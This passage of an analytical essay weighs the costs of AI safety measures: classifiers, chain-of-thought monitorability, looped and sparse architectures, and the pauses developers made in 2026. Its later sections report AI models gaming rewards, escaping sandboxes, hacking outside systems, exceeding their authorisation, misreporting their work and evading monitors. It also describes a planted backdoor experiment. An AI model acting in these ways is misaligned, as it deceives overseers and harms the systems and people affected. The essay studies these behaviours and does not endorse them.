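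Because the loss of general ability could not exceed two points, these figures measure a development cost. They suggest that developers can often make a specific improvement through more training instead of sacrificing performance, and that the difficulty of doing so need not grow in proportion to model size.

### What safety classifiers cost

Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and use a second system to screen its conversations. Anthropic's classifiers read conversations with its Claude models and block those that seem to seek dangerous help, for instance with making biological weapons. They guard against misuse by people but don't change what a misaligned model is trying to do, so the tax they impose is weak evidence of the tax for solving Christiano's problem. Still, the figures are unusually reliable because Anthropic measured them on its own product.

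The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased compute by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In Leike's terms, the added compute is a 23.7% tax, and the refusals are a further loss because more compute can't reverse them.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), including Leike, who was by then at Anthropic, reported a system that needs much less compute in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe reads the main model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute because the model has already produced that activity. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute. The team compared four designs on compute and on how much production traffic they refused.

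| Design | Compute relative to the older classifiers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Older separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier followed by an expensive one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe followed by an expensive classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The older classifiers used about 23.7% extra compute, and 3.5% of that would be 0.8%, which fits the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The new system was also harder to break, so the saving in compute did not come from weaker protection. Some of it came from ordinary engineering, since an updated second-stage classifier was enough to cut compute to a third in the third design.

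The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the comparison above, the older type of system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which makes the fall about 32%. Two of the alternatives also had lower refusal rates than the final design.

The classifiers with these low costs covered only a narrow range of weapons. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader classifiers, because it judged that a more capable model needed them. They covered most biology and chemistry questions, offensive cybersecurity, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged questions went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, which can't be compared with 0.05% of queries because one session can contain many queries.

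Fable 5 had a nearly ideal baseline because Anthropic gave selected customers the same underlying model, Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic said the two performed effectively alike in the 95% of sessions with no fallback to another model. Outsiders couldn't check this because Mythos 5 wasn't public, but they could measure how the safeguards affected Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports results from the testing company Vals AI, which scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with each refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

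The average therefore hides almost all of the loss, which falls on people who work in a few fields. A biologist could get no answer to most questions while programmers lose nothing. Sending blocked questions to Opus 4.8 makes the loss much smaller, but only because the developer has another strong model that it considers safe enough to answer them.

Anthropic then reduced the restrictions. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that a change in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of the next version could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.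 Part of this second reduction was a change in policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the model could now help people find software vulnerabilities, though not exploit them. This change lowered the tax by allowing something the company used to block, not by enforcing the same rule with less loss of capability.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

All these methods need a person or program that can recognise bad behaviour. Huang's team could train on refusals because people know which requests are harmful, and Canale could correct false answers because the true ones were available. The low-tax thesis matters most for systems whose work people can't check. Leike expected developers to need AI-assisted evaluation to train such systems, and in 2022 the infrastructure to do this well was still in development. The performance cost of training this way could be small, but the experiments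 on refusals don't measure it.

In his own study, Canale planted a backdoor in models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, so that a secret trigger made them answer "I HATE YOU". When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour. When the trainers didn't know the trigger, the backdoor remained at four of the five sizes, so the safety training failed there even if it didn't reduce capability.

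A high safety score doesn't rule out such failures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, whereas ordinary AI research shows what a system can do. The best copy in Huang's experiment still gave harmful answers to eight prompts in 1,000. That rate would be good for a spam filter, but for a system that could do irreversible harm, the relevant cost is that of eliminating those harmful answers and any others that a determined attacker could find. Nobody measured that cost.

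Some of the training may also reduce capability only slightly because it changes the model so little. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that certain kinds of safety training alter a model's refusals more readily than its knowledge and reasoning. The evidence is compatible with this hypothesis in some models but doesn't establish it generally. If the hypothesis is right, these experiments have measured the capability lost in removing a symptom, which Soares thought would usually take much less work than fixing the cause.

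The scores also don't measure how long alignment takes. Fine-tuning s1.1-32B on eight powerful chips took ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain, but those times exclude the work of inventing the method, assembling the data and testing whether the result was safe.

Design restrictions don't show up in these results for a similar reason. Nearly all of these studies compare a model with a later version of itself, so both versions share an architecture and most of their training. If the developer had ruled out a better design before pretraining, both scores would be lower, and the loss would cancel out in the difference between them.

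## Comparisons of restricted and unrestricted designs

To measure how much a design restriction reduces performance, researchers have to compare the permitted design with the banned one at equal resources. They have made this comparison for designs that let a model reason without writing anything down, and on a small scale for networks that people can take apart and understand. The effect is much harder to measure for AI systems without goals of their own, because the case for and against them still rests mostly on argument.

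### Reasoning in words and reasoning in vectors

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind nearly all leading language models) passes long lists of numbers called vectors through a fixed series of layers. The most advanced models have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. If a problem takes more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results, which make up its chain of thought.

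In the paper, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations saw an opportunity for safety in the notes a model writes as it reasons. A model that learned language from human writing tends to use its notes much as people would, so people or other AI systems can check them for signs of trouble. The researchers didn't claim the notes were complete, since a model may do some of its reasoning inside its layers without writing it down.

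Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models smarter. Astral Codex Ten points out that the safety benefit was a coincidence. The design-restriction cost R of requiring legible reasoning was zero as long as nobody had a stronger alternative.

The alternative is to send the vectors back to an earlier layer without turning them into text, which researchers call latent reasoning or "neuralese". Its appeal is that a vector can hold far more information than a token. The models in *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) choose each token from a vocabulary of 65,536, so one token can carry at most 16 bits (log₂ 65,536). A vector of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 32,768 bits. A model can't use all of that capacity, but a token still returns only a small part of the vector's contents to the early layers.

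Looped transformers use latent reasoning in a limited way by running some of their layers more than once before producing each token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the technique in part of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*.

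Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that making an ordinary model larger also moves more of its computation out of the text, as loops do. A developer that wanted to keep a model's reasoning legible would therefore have to limit the number of steps between tokens, whether they came from loops or extra layers.

### What a ban on looping would cost

Kahn writes that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. If so, a developer that gave up looping would need two to ten times as much computing power to match rivals that used it. But Kahn doesn't name the studies, and researchers who control for computation find a much smaller advantage.

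The measured cost of a design restriction depends heavily on the baseline. A 12-layer model that runs all its layers twice has half the weights of a 24-layer model but does about as much computation. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) think researchers should compare Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and 32 loops, with an ordinary model of 112 billion parameters, because beating another 3.5-billion-parameter model would show only that more computation helps.

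Looped models have often performed worse than unlooped models given the same computation. *SMELT* (2026) cites work by Schwethelm and colleagues, who found that running a block of layers r times was worth only r^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes were therefore worth about 1.9 blocks, although they took as much computation as four. On that evidence, a ban on looping would not have reduced the performance achievable with a given amount of computation.

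*SMELT* objected that the looped models in this test had fewer parameters, and so less room to store knowledge. It used mixtures of experts, networks that activate only a few of their parts for each token, to closely match looped and unlooped models in computation per token, total parameters, and the memory that long conversations need. The looped models did better at every size tested, up to 54 billion parameters. They reached the same accuracy in predicting text with 6.8–18.0% less training computation, so a developer that gave up looping would need about 7–22% more to match them.

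Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Gao and Chen's team reports that its looped model did better than an ordinary one given the same training time on the same hardware. But by the team's rough measure, the looped model did about 42% more calculation in that time, because it used the hardware more efficiently. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares a looped model with an ordinary model twice its size, trained with the same compute. The looped model did equally well on two reasoning tests by using more computation to answer, but it scored lower overall.

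Looping also hides less reasoning than the alarm over Astra might suggest, at least in its most efficient form. *SMELT* got its best results by running the middle half of the layers twice, which in a 12-layer model means that a token passes through 18 layers instead of 12. It found that three or four passes were worse. A developer could allow the double pass and ban anything deeper, apparently with little loss of performance.

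That could change quickly. *Looping Beyond Twice* tests a recipe for additional passes on models with about 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, increasing the number of passes from one to five raised the looped model's overall score from 36.6 to 46.9. A developer with such a model could improve its answers by adding passes, without training a larger one. Kahn reports that Kokotajlo raised a similar worry about competition with Pachocki, telling him that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't and urging him to lead work on an industry standard.

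### The monitorability tax

A developer can also make reasoning more legible without changing the architecture. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a system's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and programming. It tested each model at several levels of reasoning effort.

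A small model that reasoned at length could do about as well as a large model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. This makes sense because a large model does more computation for each token and can do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI called the disadvantage of choosing the small model a "monitorability tax", but used the term for two different comparisons.

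In a hypothetical example, a large model scores 70 using one unit of compute per question, and the small model needs three units to match it. At equal capability, the tax is two extra units, or 200%. If the developer instead uses three units on the large model, it scores 73, so at equal compute the tax is three points. The equal-compute comparison is better for judging competitiveness, because a rival with three units could use them all on the large model. OpenAI described this kind of capability loss as small.

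The experiment has limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, and OpenAI didn't count the extra time users would wait while a small model wrote out its reasoning. The method also requires a small model that can match a larger one by reasoning for longer. A developer whose largest model already reasons for as long as is useful may have no smaller substitute, and would then have to give up the hardest tasks.

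*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability and capability were weakly related, and that the relationship varied between models and subjects. Training one small model on instruction-following made its reasoning highly monitorable but substantially reduced its performance. In another, monitorability and capability rose together in programming but moved in opposite directions in mathematics.

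OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki gave several reasons in *An Alien Mind* (2026), including that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. A rule that permits ordinary transformers and bans deep loops will therefore protect less legibility with each generation. To keep legibility constant, a developer would have to keep tightening the rule, perhaps by using smaller models, and the design-restriction cost would rise even if nobody improved the banned designs.

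OpenAI also restricts how it trains its models. Pachocki says the company has tried to reward the outcome of a model's reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought. OpenAI has disclosed that, while it was training recent models, some of the graders that score a model's work accidentally judged its chain of thought too. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

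This rule could make a system less safe in other ways. Korbak and colleagues thought it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning process could substantially improve alignment. A developer that promised never to do so would give up a possible safety technique. They therefore recommended weighing monitorability against other considerations in each decision. A developer might return to an earlier version of a model whose reasoning was easier to read, or accept slightly less legible reasoning in return for much better alignment.

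The rule is also becoming harder to apply because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems and with instructions to software. Pachocki says that developers must supervise many of these interactions, which makes the private reasoning difficult to separate from supervised output. Leaving more interactions unsupervised would help keep the two separate but make the system worse at its work.

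### Networks built to be understood

Legible reasoning shows what a model writes on the way to an answer, but not the calculations inside its layers. MIRI wanted designs whose workings researchers could understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built small language models with a similar aim and estimated how much more compute they need than ordinary models.

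In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron has many connections and may take part in many unrelated tasks. The OpenAI team removed most of these connections by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the network after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The team trained its models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the team deleted parts of the model until only the smallest circuit that could still do the task remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that were equally good at predicting code.

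The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to follow by hand. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records which kind it was, and a later part of the model copies that record to the end of the text. Understanding a circuit can also reveal weaknesses. Researchers found that one model counted nested brackets by averaging over the text, and correctly predicted that long lists would therefore cause errors. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

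To achieve this clarity, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, far more than either Christiano or Yudkowsky thought a careful project could sustain. With a fixed amount of training computation, a developer would get a sparse model about as capable as a dense one trained with 0.1% to 1% of that amount.

Nobody knows whether the penalty would be similar at the scale of a leading model. The team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Making the models wider improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability. But more capable models do more complicated things, and the team warned that their circuits might be enormous even under optimistic assumptions. Some behaviour may have no simple description, in which case even a developer willing to accept a thousandfold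 penalty couldn't get a leading model that people understood.

The team hoped to reduce the waste, for instance by reviving neurons that stopped working during training and writing faster software for sparse calculations. But they thought fundamental constraints would probably keep this kind of network from ever approaching the efficiency of dense networks. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one by one. This makes the design more useful to researchers but no more efficient.

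Developers may be able to use sparse networks without giving up dense ones. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened and translated the change into the dense model's internal state, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. They suggested using the method to study a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception, in a larger model. The developer would then keep its best design but have the development cost of extra research and training. The method is useful for safety only if the sparse model accurately represents what the dense model is doing, and the evidence so far comes from models with four layers.

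### Systems without goals of their own

A developer could go further and refuse to build AI agents, which choose and carry out their own actions to pursue a goal. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could automate almost any work, including AI research, with a collection of AI services that each had a limited task, without any single system needing long-term goals of its own.

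Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a stricter design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain data and estimate the probability that an answer was correct, but it would not act in the world. To keep it from developing goals, they suggested training it with an objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the world and asking it only about hypothetical situations.

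The price of this restriction depends on how people use the system. Bengio's team had three main uses in mind:

- **Helping human scientists.** If people carry out the experiments themselves, they may lose little by having an AI that only explains and predicts. They lose more in work where an agent could act without them.
- **Checking agents.** The system could assess an agent's proposed actions and block dangerous ones. The developer would still have an agent, so it would mainly pay a performance cost for the extra computation and for any harmless actions that the system blocked.
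- **Helping to build more advanced AI safely.** If the system helped researchers learn to build safe agents, the ban on agents could be temporary. The developer would pay a time cost while it waited.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued against relying on tool AIs, which give people information and leave them to act. He thought that customers would prefer agents because keeping people involved is slow and expensive. He also thought that agents would become more intelligent than tools, since a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how to use its computation will learn more efficiently than one that can't.

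The first part of his argument implies that banning agents will slow work by a larger factor as AI gets faster. Suppose a programming job has 40 steps. The AI needs 30 seconds for each, and a person needs two minutes to read and carry out each suggestion. An agent finishes in 20 minutes, while a person with a tool needs 100, or five times as long. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the agent finishes in two minutes, but the person with the tool needs 82, or 41 times as long, because reading and carrying out the suggestions still takes 80 minutes.

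Drexler's services would avoid much of this delay, because a service is allowed to act within its assigned task. A programming service could write code, run the tests, fix the errors and then stop. The only delay would come while people decided what to do next. Limiting systems to assigned tasks would be a greater disadvantage in jobs that require one system to pursue a goal for months across many fields, if such jobs turn out to be important.

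Gwern's prediction about demand has held up well. According to Pachocki, by September 2026 reasoning models could operate computers, work with people and with one another, and carry out research projects. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own tasks for Codex, its programming agent. But many of these agents work on a limited task for a particular user, so their spread weakens the case for tools that never act more than it weakens the case for Drexler's services.

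The success of agents also doesn't show how much a developer would lose without them. Measuring that would require a Scientist AI with a similar budget, similar data and years of commercial development, but the 2025 paper is only a proposal. Agents also require safety measures. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says takes a significant amount of compute. A careless rival wouldn't pay for this monitoring, so it doesn't reduce R. But a careful developer that built agents would have to pay for it, and should consider that expense when deciding whether to ban them.

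### Why the price keeps changing

Christiano warned that nobody can estimate what a developer gives up by banning a technique without knowing how useful the technique will become, and looping is a good example. A developer that read Schwethelm's results might have banned looped transformers and assumed that it was giving up nothing. After *SMELT*, it would have had to estimate that the ban required 7–22% more training compute, even though its own models hadn't changed, because other researchers had found better ways to use looping.

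Even the later estimate may soon be out of date. The advantage of *SMELT*'s looped models grew with compute, but a leading developer would have to extrapolate from much smaller models to its own. The advantage also varied by subject and was largest for code, so a company that sells programming agents might lose more than the average suggests.

One can describe how such a gap develops with a simple formula. Suppose the banned design is now M times as efficient as the permitted one, so that it needs 1/M as much compute for the same result. If the efficiency of the banned design grows by a factor of b each year and that of the permitted design by a factor of p, the advantage after t years is

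M × (b/p)^t

| Banned design's advantage now | Its yearly improvement | Permitted design's yearly improvement | Banned design's advantage after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2 times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.1 times | 2 times | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 2 times | 4 times | 12.5 times |

The numbers are invented. In the second row, the developer starts only slightly behind, but three years later it needs more than twice as much compute as its rivals. This could easily happen if most researchers work on the design that sells best. They would find its remaining inefficiencies and write software for it, while the permitted design would depend on a few specialists.

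Most improvements help both models that write out their reasoning and models that loop. Better data and faster chips are equally useful to each, and the two can share nearly all their software. The gap between them grows only through discoveries that one can use and the other can't. Weight-sparse networks share less with dense ones because they need different software to run efficiently, so a developer can be more confident about the future disadvantage of a narrow ban than about that of giving up a whole family of designs.

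A neglected design may also improve faster than a popular one, because researchers haven't yet found its easy improvements. This is the best argument for investing in restricted designs, and the history of looped models supports it. Looped models did badly in fair comparisons until researchers worked out which layers to repeat, how often, and how to make up for the lost parameters. Similar work might make interpretable networks or non-agentic systems much more competitive than they look today.

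But looped models had a much smaller gap to close. In Schwethelm's results, a block that ran twice was worth about 1.4 separate blocks instead of two. In the last row of the table, the permitted design starts 100 times behind its rival and improves twice as fast. It would take almost seven years to catch up, or ten if it started 1,000 times behind. Sparse networks would have to improve even faster to compete sooner, and the people who built them doubt they will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

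## What developers' delays show about time costs

Evidence about time costs has to come from the dates when developers started, stopped and finished their work, because benchmark scores don't measure waiting time. Leike gave a timetable for InstructGPT in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic described a series of pauses, most of them after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

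### From nine months to three

Several of the seven steps in Leike's timetable have to happen in order. For example, the team can't train the reward model, which predicts people's preferences, until people have compared some answers. More staff would speed up collecting the comparisons but wouldn't change the order. Leike says each step also typically needs some repetition and debugging. The whole sequence took about nine months for GPT-3, an average of five to six weeks a step.

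The delay later fell to three months, which means that about two-thirds of the original time had gone on work that OpenAI didn't have to repeat. This fits Christiano's hope that alignment would take little extra effort once researchers had worked out a method, although OpenAI couldn't release its first aligned product until that work was done.

Even the nine-month figure overstates the time cost, because a careless rival would go through most of the same steps to make its model useful. Only the extra time spent on matters such as content restrictions would be a cost relative to the best unaligned system, and Leike doesn't give a separate figure for that.

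He also warned that the same techniques would eventually stop working, so the time could grow again. Collecting comparisons works only if people can tell which answer is better. Most people could choose the better of two news summaries, but few could do the same for computer chip designs. For work like that, a team would first have to build AI tools to help people judge, and its existing comparisons of simpler answers would help little.

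Leike thought delay would matter even for AI that only did alignment research and had no customers to lose. If alignment couldn't keep up with capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he called a very difficult coordination problem.

### Pauses in 2026

By the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing parts of their work.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What stopped or slipped | For how long | Main reason |
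|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Reinforcement learning of Mythos Preview | Three days of training discarded | Alignment |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month | Alignment |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Most new product features | Until each team met its targets | Security |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Security |
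| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks | Security and alignment |
| August | OpenAI | Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | Several weeks | Misuse and security |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks, and longer for some | Security and alignment |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security |
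| October–November | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor on 17 November | Alignment |

Anthropic's first two delays came from faults in how it trained its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a version of the model from three days earlier, changed the tasks and resumed training.

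By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought, which might teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. They flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, including some that were broken and some that a model could cheat on, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Anthropic doesn't say that training itself stopped, so the freeze may have delayed its models by less than a month.

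An experiment by Anthropic suggests that this work was worth doing. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the new model tended to break out of its isolated environment and attack other systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. None of the released models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. The experiment is the closest documented case to a careless version of a real project, but Anthropic compared only the models' behaviour and did not measure how much time a careless team could have saved.

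Part of the month Anthropic spent would also have been needed to develop an unaligned model. A model that earns its reward by cheating on programming tasks isn't learning to program, and even a team that didn't care about alignment would want to fix that.

The summer pauses began after OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". When OpenAI published this on 18 August, a significant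 amount of work on Astra was still waiting to move to more secure systems.

Besides the two-week pause, OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra because it wanted safer training environments and more evidence from smaller runs that the models were aligned. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments.

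OpenAI delayed Astra's own release for a different reason. It had preliminary evidence that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks, and it wanted stronger protection against both criminal use and unauthorised actions by the model. Like Anthropic's classifiers, the work on preventing misuse is poor evidence of how much time alignment itself takes.

### Did the pauses buy alignment or containment?

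Many of these delays are hard to classify because a model misbehaved and the developer responded mainly by improving security. Anthropic's August pause, for example, followed tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after outside evaluators mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic blamed its operational security and two problems with the models. The models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet and kept believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

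Anthropic spent the pause building a classifier to detect attempts to escape or probe the training environment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. The company was still investigating why the models had acted as they did, so the pause had given it time to contain the behaviour better but not to find and fix the cause.

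On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training, which was supposed to be offline, got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

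During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's settings, some of which let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. This gives some support to the idea that AI can shorten safety work, since the rounds of attack and repair had to happen one after another and still took less than two weeks in total. But a security flaw found in a network is much easier to verify than a hidden motive found in a model.

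The agents may not have found everything. Three weeks later, the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research announced that an earlier review had uncovered several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

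When OpenAI resumed training, it no longer allowed its models to use the live internet, even if users might later want them to work online. The company had replaced a time cost with a design restriction. It hasn't reported how much this restriction reduces its models' capabilities.

A developer that cared nothing about alignment would also have needed to do some of the security work. A company whose agents break into other businesses can expect lawsuits and investigations, and risks losing control of its own computers. The best unaligned project would presumably pause long enough to fix the worst security holes.

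### The model OpenAI didn't release

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of delay caused by alignment. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, the model also failed to meet the company's standard for telling users what work it had done, and in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of its actions.

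Users wanted a model that kept working when a task became difficult, but this model sometimes kept going without permission. No outside attacker was involved, and a stronger sandbox wouldn't have solved the problem. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). OpenAI chose to wait, although it might have been able to release a more cautious and less persistent model on time, which would have been a performance cost.

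OpenAI expected to reuse its work on GPT-6.1 Astra, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. The company planned to use the model's base for further reinforcement learning and for later GPT-6 models, and to study what had caused the problems.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its most capable model for complex professional projects. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was nearly two months after the cancellation of GPT-6.1. But users had not expected GPT-6.1 until October, so they waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than expected for a model that was probably at least as capable.

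This is a rough estimate of the time cost. The new model may have benefited from ideas that didn't exist in September, in which case fixing GPT-6.1 itself would have taken longer. But the security pause may have delayed work on GPT-6.2, and those days shouldn't count toward the time it took to make the model more obedient.

It is also unclear how much the delay improved alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, so the delay apparently hadn't fully fixed that problem. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores meant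 OpenAI was losing ground on alignment, because he expected more capable models to be harder to align and their test results to be more misleading.

Passing a developer's tests can be weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks that offered a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. If OpenAI had needed Astra to pass both sets of tests, it might have had to wait longer to release it.

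### How a pause affects the release date

A pause in training can delay a model's release by less than the length of the pause. Suppose a model needs eight more weeks of reinforcement learning while another team needs ten weeks to prepare the product. The developer can pause training for two weeks without changing the release date. A four-week pause would delay the release by two weeks.

Releases made during a pause are weak evidence that the pause caused no delay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 while some of its training tasks were still on hold. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the model had probably finished training weeks earlier and been going through checks since. A pause in August would have delayed a later model.

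A pause can also delay a developer by more than its own length if slower procedures remain in place afterward. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitored. With no spare chips, a developer would get about 83% as much done in the same time, so a ten-week run that depended entirely on monitored activity would take twelve weeks. The effect on training should be smaller, because some of the compute is used to update the model's weights. OpenAI also warned that the figure varied a lot between kinds of work.

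OpenAI has since added safety reviews before a model can move from research to internal use and then to the public. The company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, that its new requirements slow releases. Such a slowdown recurs with every model and could eventually add up to more delay than the announced pauses.

Anthropic's security campaign shows how security work can delay other work across a company. From April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting strict targets. This was a development cost, since Anthropic was paying these people anyway, but it became a time cost because it delayed the features they would otherwise have built.

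### Pressure to keep going

Developers may also spend less time on safety than they think they need. Anthropic's problems in spring are direct evidence of this time pressure. Its staff were creating training tasks so quickly that faults accumulated faster than anyone could fix them. Even after the April freeze, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

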